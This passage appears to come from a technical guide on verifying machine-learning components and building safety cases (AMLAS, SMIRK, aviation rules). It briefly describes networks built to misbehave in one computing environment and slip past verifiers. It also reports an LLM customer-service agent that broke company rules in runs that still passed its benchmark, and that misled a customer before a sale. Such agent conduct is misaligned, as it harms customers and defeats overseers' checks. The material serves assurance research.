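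Jia and colleagues judged all eight risks acceptable without further controls. The model stayed the same, so reopening the hazard analysis didn't mean reopening the model's training. The risk ratings are qualitative judgements by a team that included two people from Paige, and the published cases illustrate only four of the hazards, leaving out the map that marks too little. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the publication of findings from the wider study and presented them as evidence that hospitals can use the system safely.

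If hospitals later found that the map often marked too little tissue, the team would need an ML safety requirement for the map, such as a minimum share of each tumour that it must cover. Checking that requirement would take new data, because Paige trained the detection model using only each slide's overall diagnosis, without outlines of the cancer. Pathologists would have to outline tumours on a set of verification slides before anyone could measure how much of each tumour the map missed.

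## Which evidence still holds after the model changes

Most fixes for a failed verification change the model, and so does preparing a verified model for release. The verification log then covers an earlier version of the model, and the team has to decide which entries still apply to the version that will be deployed.

### Conversion to the target hardware

Developers usually train a network on graphics processors that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. A car's computer has less memory and power. Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale, often one with 256 levels. On a scale with steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38/127, or about 0.2992. No weight moves by more than 0.004, but one unit in the network may add up 1,000 weighted inputs. If those inputs all equal 1, the sum could shift by almost 4 in the worst case.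 Independent rounding errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.07.

A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the chip. To save time, it may merge operations or choose a different algorithm for the same calculation. These changes would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a computer the order of additions affects the rounding. *TAO* (2025) lists merged operations, scheduling and the order of additions as reasons a deployed network's outputs can vary.

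For this reason, Paterson and colleagues have the stop-sign team rerun its verification on the car's hardware and show that the converted detector still meets the original targets for missed signs, false signs and position. They apply the same deployment checks to every later update. A new version of a software library also needs evidence that it is compatible with the old one. In aviation, EASA's 2021 *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which the agency has since replaced, lists implementing the trained model and verifying the resulting "inference model" as separate steps.

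The team can reuse its verification images to test the converted model, because the conversion needs no information from them. Quantisation tools often need sample images to set their scales, but those should come from the development data. The team should compare the two versions image by image, since both could miss 38 signs in 1,000 but miss different ones.

Unlabelled images are useful here too, because a team can check whether two models disagree about an image without labelling it (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019, *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*). Suppose the team takes one picture from each of 2,995 approaches to known stop signs, and the original and converted detectors always agree on whether a sign is present. The team can then be 95% confident that the detectors disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such pictures. If the original detector's miss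 rate has an upper bound of 4%, the converted detector's has an upper bound of 4.1%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

### Rounding errors and mathematical proofs

A test on the device includes the device's rounding automatically, but most solvers reason about exact real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back down to 2²⁴. This makes the order of a sum matter:

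> (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
> (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Even a very simple property that holds over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), is a common component of neural networks, and over the real numbers it never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, but at about 15.000003 it gives 0.93749994.

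Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate robustness proofs. They started with 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs for which a solver had proved that slight pixel changes would not alter the network's answer. They dimmed each picture until the solver could only just complete the proof, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added tiny random variations to it. They did this for five standard ways of running the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the proof covered but the network classified differently.

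The result depended heavily on the implementation. On a graphics processor, a fast algorithm called Winograd convolution produced counterexamples in 32 of 64 cases, and ordinary matrix multiplication produced them in 8. The researchers had pushed every picture to the edge of what the solver could prove, so these are not failure rates for ordinary pictures.

For ordinary pictures, the danger seems much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a method that proves robustness with one inequality:

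> m > L × ε

Here m is the winning class's lead over a competitor, L is the most that the lead can change per unit of change in the picture, and ε is the largest permitted change. If m is 1.8, L is 4 and ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the answer cannot change. Murray searched for errors in such proofs for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. At the usual limits, where ε was between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray overturned none of the proofs for test pictures. Counterexamples appeared only at values of ε up to about 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic they appeared at values up to about 0.009, so moving to a less precise chip narrows the gap between the usual limits and the values at which proofs can fail.

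Someone who controls the weights can do far more damage. Murray altered the digit classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger while keeping its accuracy at 98%. The method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. None of the verifiers they tested caught them all. A team that downloads or buys a network should therefore take rounding more seriously than one that trained its own.

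One remedy is to prove a separate limit on the effect of rounding, as Murray does for every picture within the permitted change. In the example above, suppose rounding can alter the lead by at most 0.1 for the original picture and 0.1 for the changed one. The proof still holds, because 1.8 is more than 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.1. This check takes milliseconds per picture. Most of the models Murray tried lost few certificates, but all of them were simple, fully connected networks.

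The same reasoning can extend a proof to a quantised model. If a solver has proved that an output never exceeds 1 and the requirement allows 1.5, the quantised model still meets the requirement as long as quantisation changes the output by less than 0.5. The team has to prove that limit for every permitted input, because a difference that is small on a few thousand test images could be much larger on other inputs. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for input changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing without a bound on the error.

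Quantisation can even make proofs more reliable. If every weight is a multiple of one step size and every activation is a multiple of another, any exact sum of weights times activations is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. Rounding each computed sum to the nearest such multiple then removes the floating-point error, provided the error is always less than half the spacing between multiples. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, but the solver must then analyse the quantised network instead of the original.

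Engineers could also try to verify the program that runs on the device, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 small programs containing neural networks or parts of them. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on about 11% of the programs and wrong verdicts on about 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

For now, a proof about a deployed network needs a precise description of the environment the network runs in. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to be much easier when the numerical precision and the order of operations are fixed and known. The log should therefore record the chip, number format, library versions and batch size, because each can affect rounding.

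### Negative flips after retraining

Retraining can change every weight, so a model that is better on average may fail on inputs its predecessor handled correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call this a negative flip. In a positive flip, the new model corrects an old mistake. They define the negative flip rate as:

> inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all test inputs

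Suppose an old detector misses 50 of 1,000 signs and a new one misses 40. The new detector may have found 35 of the signs that the old one missed and missed 25 that the old one found, a negative flip rate of 2.5%. The lower total doesn't show those 25 new failures. It is also weak evidence that the new detector is better, because two equally good detectors would produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time.

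Flips occur even when the developers change nothing on purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a large image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips split evenly between new errors and corrections, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images.

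Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, examined a more realistic update. Their old model recognised half of the ImageNet classes, and a larger new one learned all of them. These are the results on the classes that both models knew, together with a simple retraining by Yan and colleagues:

| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
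|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of network, retrained on the same data | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the old model | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Larger network with twice as many classes | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% |
| The same, with training that protects the old classes | 25.55% | 19.84% | 3.49% |

In the third row, the new model corrected about three old mistakes for every two it introduced. These classifiers make far more errors than would be acceptable in a stop-sign detector, so their flip rates would not apply to one. The share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make may be more useful. That share was 21% and 28% in the two updates without special training.

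Both remedies use the old model during training. Yan and colleagues penalise the new model for producing different scores from the old one, and increase the penalty on examples that the old one got right. Ricci and colleagues also give the new classes a bonus during training, so the network has to recognise an old class by a wider margin to overcome it. The developers remove the bonus before use. Neither method eliminates negative flips, so the team still has to look for them.

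To find regressions after a model update, a verifier has to rerun the whole test set. Rerunning only the borderline cases could miss some regressions, because according to *ELODI* (2022) negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, typically include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to language models, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output probabilities, and found that no sign was best for every task and update. On a set of 164 programming problems, each update broke at least 10 that the old model had solved. The old models had solved at most 125, so each update lost at least 8% of the old model's successes.

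The verifiers should then sort the flips by condition and danger. Twenty-five new misses scattered among distant signs may be harmless, but if they are all on one approach to a junction, the car may not stop there.

### What to keep, rerun or discard

| Evidence | After conversion to the device | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements and operating domain | Keep | Keep, unless the model has a new task or setting |
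| Verification images and labels | Keep | Keep, but allow for what the developers have learned about them |
| Failure rates and robustness curves | Rerun on the device | Discard and measure again |
| Proofs | Keep if the proved margin exceeds the largest possible change in the output; otherwise rerun | Rerun, using the old proof as a guide |
| Counterexamples | Rerun | Rerun as regression tests |

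The old model's record on the road is harder to classify. A million kilometres without a crash is evidence about the old weights. An assessor might use it to justify some prior confidence in the new model, but would have to explain why retraining should preserve the old model's reliability. Negative flips, which are inputs the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, are a reason to doubt that it does. The team can decide how to treat this evidence before the first release, much as makers of medical devices can agree a plan for future changes with a regulator.

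Although retraining invalidates a proof, incremental verification can use the old proof to find a new one. The earlier two-input network shows how. A solver proved that its output never exceeds 1.5 by considering x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately. Suppose retraining changes the weights slightly:

> h₁ = ReLU(1.02x₁ − 0.97x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(0.98x₂ − 1.01x₁)
> y = h₁ + h₂

Calculating each range separately gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which neither proves nor disproves the requirement. The solver can try the old split first. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1.02. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is at most 0.05 and h₂ is at most 0.98, so y is at most 1.03. The old split therefore proves the requirement again, without the solver having to search for a split.

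For larger networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, the search takes most of the time. The time saved depends on how much the network has changed. After light retraining, most of the old splits may still be useful, but after a change of architecture there may be nothing to reuse. The new proof is as strong as one made from scratch, because the solver recalculates every bound with the new weights.

### How feedback wears out the verification data

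Because each reported result reveals something about the verification data, a team that reuses the data needs more of it. If the team wants the measured accuracy to be no more than ε above the true accuracy, except with probability δ, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples:

> n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 34,539 samples. (Protecting against errors in both directions would take 38,005, but for safety the main danger is a score that is too high.)

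Renggli and colleagues calculated how many samples are needed for ease.ml/ci, a system that tests each new version of a model as developers submit it. If the team has to judge ten models and the developers finalize all ten in advance, the team divides δ by ten and needs 46,052 samples, which it can use for every model.

If the developers hear "pass" or "fail" after each test, their next model may depend on the answer. There is one possible first model, but there are two possible second models, four third models and so on up to 512 tenth models, making 1,023 in all. The data must give an accurate score for every model that the developers might have submitted. The formula of Renggli and colleagues uses 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives:

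> n = ln(1,024 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) = 69,196

A fresh set for each model would take ten times 46,052, or about 460,500 samples. Reusing one set needs far fewer samples because ten one-word answers reveal so little about it.

The same reasoning applies to the simpler test in which a model must make no mistakes. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for one model at 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. Reusing one test set for ten successive pass-or-fail decisions requires 988 tests, while using a fresh set for each decision requires 5,280 in total.

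Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise that suits safety releases. Developers may keep submitting models until one passes. The data set is then retired, and the developers may have it for their own use. Because they can have seen only failures before each new attempt, 46,052 samples are enough for up to ten attempts.

Testing requires even less data if successive models are similar. With 32 models, an error of 0.01, 99.99% reliability and no feedback to the developers, the basic method needs 267,385 samples to check that each model improves on the last. About 29,000 are enough if each model changes at most 10% of the previous model's predictions. People need to label only the samples on which the two models disagree, roughly 2,200 for each new model. Negative flips can occur only in these samples.

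### When the developers see individual failures

A pass-or-fail answer is rarely enough to fix a dangerous model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how the cost grows with the amount of information released. If the verifiers could send any of R different reports, the probability of a misleading result on the next model rises by a factor of at most R. Replacing 1/δ with R/δ in the formula restores the original guarantee:

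| What the developers learn | Possible reports | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 34,539 |
| Ten pass-or-fail answers | 1,024 | 69,196 |
| Which of the 1,728 combinations of conditions was worst | 1,728 | 71,813 |
| Which 20 images failed | About 10¹⁰³ | About 1.2 million |

Verifiers who tell developers that a model fails in a certain condition, such as dense fog with a half-hidden sign, reveal little more information than they would with ten pass-or-fail answers. Naming 20 images reveals so much that the guarantee becomes impractical to maintain. These are worst-case figures, but the worst case could happen. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 1,000 signs, the verifiers hand over all 40 images, and the developers train the model until it finds those signs. The model may then score perfectly on the verification set while still missing almost 4% of signs on the road.

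Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, a program that controls developers' access to hidden test data. When the developers submit a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, and the developers learn nothing more about the test score. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which it stops answering. A team can submit a very large number of models this way, provided few of them show a large gap.

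The method is a poor fit for safety verification. Verification images are deliberately harder than the development data, so the gap would often be large and the budget would soon run out. The program also returns averages, but the developers need to know what kind of sign the detector missed.

Reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than it could in the worst case. Researchers have tested models on the same ImageNet images for years, and entrants in Kaggle competitions also reuse a test set many times. In both cases, models that did better on the old test have generally done better on new data too, which is encouraging for teams that only need to pick the best of several candidates.

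A safety team also needs an accurate score, because it has to know whether the miss rate is below 5%. ImageNet models scored noticeably lower on newly collected images, although differences between the old and new images probably explain more of the drop than reuse of the test set does. Averages over tens of thousands of photographs are also weak evidence about a rare condition with 20 test images, where learning about a few failures could change the result completely.

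The more important difference is how people respond to failures. Researchers can look at the ImageNet images their models get wrong, but they normally try to improve the model as a whole and do not train on those images. In safety work, someone has to explain each dangerous failure and show that the next version corrects it. Developers therefore have the information they need to fit the model to particular test cases and a strong reason to do so, which means the experience with ImageNet and Kaggle is weak reassurance.

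A team can prepare for model changes by dividing its verification data into sealed batches before the first test, keeping all images from the same place in the same batch. The verifiers open one batch and tell the developers under which conditions the model failed. If the developers need to see the images themselves, that batch becomes a regression set, which can show whether a known fault has returned. Once the developers have corrected the model, the verifiers measure its failure rate on a new batch.

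## How the evidence is assembled into a safety case

Once the verifiers have a result for every requirement, on the version of the model that the team will release, someone has to explain why those results justify using the model. In AMLAS, this explanation is the verification argument.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. A diagram has six main kinds of element:

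- A goal is a claim, such as "the detector meets its requirement in fog".
- A strategy explains how narrower claims add up to a broader one.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context states what a claim refers to, such as one version of the model.
- An assumption is something the argument takes for granted.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice.

Lines connect each claim to whatever supports it, so a reader can start at the top and follow the reasoning down. A small diamond marks a claim that has no support yet.

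AMLAS supplies each argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details of a particular system. A pattern saves work and makes it harder to forget a step, but the completed argument may still be unsound. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

### The verification argument in AMLAS

The team fills in one copy of the verification pattern for each ML safety requirement. The 2025 version has this structure:

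- G5.1: The model meets the requirement.
  - G5.2: Verification was independent of development.
  - G5.3: The model meets the requirement on the test data.
    - G5.5: The test results show this.
    - G5.9: The test data is sufficient to check what the requirement intends.
    - G5.6: The test platform is close enough to the real one.
  - G5.4: The model has the formally specified properties, which express the requirement (J5.2).
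    - G5.7: The proofs hold.
    - G5.8: The formal model matches the real model and its surroundings.

For example, the stop-sign detector must keep a mean average precision of 0.90 in every listed condition. A test report supports G5.5 if the lower confidence bound stays above 0.90 in each condition. The report would be weak evidence about UK roads if all the pictures came from one German city, so the team also needs G5.9. It needs G5.6 because the detector may perform differently on the car's computer than in the laboratory.

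If the team uses proofs, the solver's output supports G5.7. J5.2 explains why the property expresses the requirement, and G5.8 covers everything the solver simplified, such as rounding. The team must also justify its choice of methods in J5.1.

The separate claim about test data is an improvement because a reviewer can see at once in the diagram whether anything supports it. In their 2021 text, Hawkins and colleagues don't describe such a claim, and instead ask the team to justify its data in the verification log.

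J5.2 is a GSN justification, a statement with no evidence beneath it, yet this is the step where a correct proof is most likely to mislead. The ACAS Xu property that covered only the last second before two aircraft met is an example. A team that relies on proofs would do better to make J5.2 a claim too, and support it with an expert review and a list of the situations the property leaves out. G5.6 and G5.8 are already claims, but Hawkins and colleagues don't develop them further, so each team has to work out how to support them.

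The argument also depends on the assumption that the safety analysts gave the component the right requirements. If they forgot hand-held signs, for example, the car could be unsafe even if every claim in the verification argument were true. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole system to justify this assumption.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would undermine it | Can testing or proof alone carry it? |
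|---|---|---|---|
| G5.1: requirement met | Support for G5.2 and for every claim under testing or proof | A violation, an inconclusive result, or a pass mark looser than the requirement | Testing can for a failure rate, and proof can for a rule without exceptions, if the supporting claims hold |
| G5.2: independence | Records of who did the work and who saw the data | Shared places or patients; developers who saw the failing images | Neither |
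| G5.5: tests pass | Results for each condition, with confidence bounds | Correlated images, wrong labels, repeated attempts | Testing can |
| G5.9: sufficient data | Comparison of the data with the operating domain; checks on synthetic images | A missing condition, such as snow; artificial fog unlike real fog | Neither |
| G5.6: representative platform | The same tests on the final hardware; simulated runs repeated on a track | A different camera, number format or software library | Testing can, if it uses the real platform |
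| G5.7: proofs hold | Solver results, with certificates where possible | A solver error; timeouts left out of the count | Proof can |
| J5.2: properties express the requirement | A written translation and an expert review | Limits too narrow to matter; a wrong symbol | Neither |
| G5.8: faithful formal model | A bound on rounding; measurements that support the model of the surroundings | Different weights or arithmetic; an oversimplified environment | Neither: proof can bound rounding, but the surroundings need measurement |

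More tests or a faster solver cannot settle G5.2, G5.9 or J5.2, because these depend on how people worked and on the real operating conditions. A reviewer should therefore examine them at least as closely as the scores.

### What every case needs, and what depends on criticality

Hawkins and colleagues use the word "shall" for the parts of AMLAS that no team may omit. Whatever the model does, the team must:

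- verify every ML safety requirement in at least one way and record the result
- keep verification sufficiently independent and record how
- show which operating conditions, and which combinations of them, the evidence covers
- justify any formal properties and show that the formal model is valid
- predict the errors the model will make and design the system to cope with them
- test the complete system in realistic scenarios, and monitor the main assumptions once it is in use
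- repeat the deployment steps for every update

The confidence level, number of tests, degree of independence and use of outside reviewers should all depend on how much harm an error could do. If a detector only displays the speed limit on the dashboard, a few hundred tests by a colleague may be enough. A detector that controls whether the car stops needs far more tests, probably run by a separate organisation.

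Designers can make a model less critical by changing the system around it. If a conventional component provides a backup, Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to demand less of the model, as long as the requirements reflect this. A person can also act as the backup, as when a clinician examines each scan without relying on the model. The team must then account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

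### Passing known errors to the system's designers

A violated requirement makes G5.1 false. If the team doesn't improve the model, it can only claim a weaker requirement that the model does meet, and the designers have to compensate elsewhere in the system. In the earlier dense fog example, the team could limit its claim to stop signs within 40 metres, provided the car slows down.

In the 2021 version of AMLAS, the team records such weaknesses in an erroneous behaviour log, using the findings of internal testing and verification. A useful entry might look like this:

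| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Fog with a visibility of 100 metres |
| Error | The detector misses signs 40 to 80 metres away |
| Observed rate | 80 of 200, with an upper bound of about 46% |
| How the car can recognise the condition | A separate visibility sensor |
| Response | Slow to 40 kilometres an hour |

The designers then have to argue that the system can detect each kind of error that matters and will respond safely. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames. The car uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if all five frames were always right or wrong together. The log should therefore record how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

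The 2025 version replaces the error log with a log of deployment assumptions. A team needs both, because an assumption such as "daylight only" gives the designers no information about how the model fails in daylight.

### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete, public safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The team, from Swedish research institutes and companies, believes this was the first full use of AMLAS by people who had not developed the method. SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately simple: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

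When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the camera image to a YOLOv5 detector with about 7.5 million weights. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This anomaly detector compresses and rebuilds the image, and a poor reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar. It is meant to stop the car from braking for objects that are not people. The car brakes only if the image passes both networks and a few simple rules.

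Borg and colleagues generated all the images in a driving simulator and divided them by the figure shown. The developers trained the detector on images of two men and a woman. The 208,884 verification images showed a different woman, a child and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that should not cause braking. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification. They used only tests because they considered formal methods not mature enough for such a network.

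| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit of 50. However, neither version of the system meets all the written requirements. The detector alone makes too many false detections, and adding the anomaly detector produces too many runs with repeated misses. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete system met every requirement, but the verification report applied a limit of 3% instead of 1% to the last row, so a result of 2.3% passed.

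The anomaly detector raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. The worker appears in about a third of the nearby images with pedestrians, so the system missed the worker in about 9% of the nearby images that included one. This is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate was 3.2%. The anomaly detector's training data included no construction workers, so it probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and checked that the results for them met the limits, but the system performed much worse on the worker at close range.

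SMIRK also never reconsiders an object it has rejected. One mistaken rejection therefore leaves the driver to brake, however clear the later images are.

The 0.21% false detection rate in the table also needs careful interpretation, because 97% of the images contain a pedestrian. About half of the detector's 330 false detections were pyramids, which amounts to nearly 3% of the images without a pedestrian. The anomaly detector rejected every shape, but these images came from only 40 simulated crossings by two kinds of object.

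Borg and colleagues used pairwise testing to choose 25 pedestrian encounters for the system tests from 2,430 combinations. SMIRK passed all 25, although two ended in a collision. In one of these, a car travelling at 16 metres per second had barely slowed, to 15.99, when it hit a running pedestrian. This counted as a pass because the test required only that the car begin to brake. Eight test runs used the construction worker, including four with slightly varied settings, and the car braked in all of them. A system that failed to brake in 9% of such runs would still brake in all eight about half the time.

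AMLAS calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items, and Borg and colleagues provided them all, including the source code and 185 gigabytes of data. Their error log records problems with distant children and partly visible pedestrians. The complete system detected only 78% of pedestrians who touched the edge of the image. The log also records that the anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres.

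They acknowledge other gaps. The simulated world contained only what someone had added, so it had very few objects that the detector might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The companies were reluctant to accept any liability, so the authors removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which makes independence harder to check. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

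### How a complete argument can still mislead

People who write a safety case want to show that the system is safe, so they may overlook evidence that it isn't. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. A diagram with a document beneath every claim can make the bias worse, because the case looks complete. In SMIRK's safety case, the test report supporting the claim that its tests passed used the wrong limit. Three authors from the two organisations that developed the model also decided whether two of the final requirement-based tests had passed.

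One remedy is to make doubts part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, the team records each reason a claim might be false, called a defeater. It then has to answer the defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater might have been that the anomaly detector could reject people in unfamiliar clothing. To answer it, the team would have had to compare the miss rates for each figure at close range, which would have revealed the problem with the construction worker.

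Independent reviewers can raise doubts that did not occur to the authors, but they need access to the details. A reviewer who reads only the diagram would be unlikely to notice a limit of 3% where the requirement is 1%. Borg and colleagues published enough figures for an outsider to find both problems, which is a strong argument for publishing a case in full. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case, and that a registry keep the approved versions.

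Even an honestly written argument doesn't show how confident a reader should be in its conclusion. The testing route depends on four claims: independence, good results, sufficient data and a representative platform. If a team is 95% sure of each, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The team can calculate its confidence in the test results, but its confidence that the data is sufficient is a judgement. A precise statistical bound at the bottom of the diagram can therefore make the top claim look more certain than it is.

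Several pieces of evidence may also share a hidden assumption. Suppose a test and a proof about fog each have a 5% chance of misleading the team. If the causes are independent, both will mislead the team 0.25% of the time. But if both use the same haze formula, and there is a 4% chance that the formula is wrong in a way that makes both misleading, the figure rises to at least 4%. SMIRK's verifiers worked for a different company from the developers, but both groups used images from the same simulator, so an error in the simulator could affect both training and verification.

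Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. A benchmark had scored each run as a success or failure, and Huang trained a monitor on those scores. The monitor and the benchmark flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with the 93 that would be expected if their verdicts were unrelated. This agreement adds little confidence, because the monitor had learned from the benchmark. The monitor also detected none of the 30 runs in which the agent broke a rule that the benchmark did not check.

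Evidence from different sources helps only if the sources can fail for different reasons. For the stop-sign detector, photographs of real fog would add more than a second set of images made with the same formula. For SMIRK, even another simulator could help, because Borg and colleagues had found that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators.

### Extending the pattern to reinforcement learning

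A model trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions that affect what it encounters next, so its verifiers cannot rely on a fixed set of labelled inputs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* replaces the verification data with a verification plan, which describes the situations to put the model in and how to judge its actions. The developers have no access to the plan while they build the model. In effect, the claim that the data is sufficient becomes a claim that the plan is sufficient.

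The paper tries this on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out:

| | Limit | 500 random starts | 250 starts near an obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Trips that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

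The vehicle missed two of the three limits when it started near the obstacle, so the researchers recommended going back to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. With random starts, it succeeded in 304 of 500 trips, but the lower 95% bound on the success rate is about 57%, so this result is inconclusive. The safety requirement also limits each stay in an unsafe zone to 20 time steps, and an average of 15.5 doesn't show that every trip met that limit.

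Model checking is a form of formal verification that calculates the probability of reaching certain states. The verifiers reduced the vehicle's situation to its distances from objects, remaining energy and stage of journey, and estimated the probability of each change between these states from 5,000 simulated trips. The calculation can be exact, but it provides little independent confirmation of the tests because its inputs are estimates from the same simulator. G5.8 depends on both the simplification and these estimates.

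The printed properties also show why J5.2 matters. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but one property requires code 2 with a probability of at least 60%, which would mean the vehicle has to crash on most trips. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the codes were probably swapped only in the text. A model checker would not detect this mistake, because it only checks whether the model satisfies the property as written.

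### Extending it to language-model agents

Lee and colleagues explain why language models fit traditional safety cases poorly. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot list every hazard in advance. Many tasks have no settled right answer to test against. A company may also build its product on another firm's model, which that firm can change without notice. Lee and colleagues propose patterns for updating a case as the model changes and for comparing a system with the one it replaces. They point out that the older system may never have had a formal safety assessment, in which case showing that the new one is no worse doesn't establish that either is safe.

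A test of outcomes can miss many faults, as the runs that Huang studied show. The agent, a language model from February 2025, handled requests to a simulated phone company. Of the 456 runs, 231 failed the benchmark, which mainly checked the final outcome. Checking the agent's actions against the company's rules raised the number of runs with a suspected fault to 391. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after it has seen that the line's contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and 22 of those runs passed the benchmark.

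In one run, the agent followed the rule to check a customer's data use before selling, but it sold the customer more data after telling them that plenty remained. A third method, which checked whether the agent's findings supported its actions, caught the mistake. This method and the trained monitor brought the total to 407 runs. Huang doesn't treat the other 49 as evidence of compliance, because each method checks for only certain kinds of fault.

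Huang records each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The last category would be a useful addition to an AMLAS case because it lists requirements that none of the team's methods can check. Huang also states what each result applies to. A software gate that blocks commands to restore a line whose contract has ended can guarantee that the agent never restores such a line, provided every restore command passes through the gate. But the agent with the gate is a different system, so the original agent's other test results don't automatically apply to it.

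For a language-model agent, the context in the safety argument has to name the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and its expected users and tasks, because a change to any of these can change how the agent behaves. If the supplier updates the model, the old test results describe only the previous system, and the team has to establish G5.5 again for the new one.

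## What aviation, road and medical rules ask for

The people who decide whether to accept a safety case follow the rules of their own industry. As of December 2026, most of the rules on machine learning are drafts, guidance or voluntary standards, and few are binding law. None of the main ones sets a single failure rate that every model must meet.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They work down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, then back up again, testing each level against its requirements. EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine vision for aircraft, to add a second V for machine learning. The diagram in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) contains these steps:

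1. Engineers derive the requirements for the ML component from those for the system.
2. They collect and prepare the data.
3. They plan the learning process and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model.
5. They convert it into the version that will run on board, called the inference model.
6. They verify the inference model and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. They independently verify the data and the learning process, then check the requirements for the component and the system.

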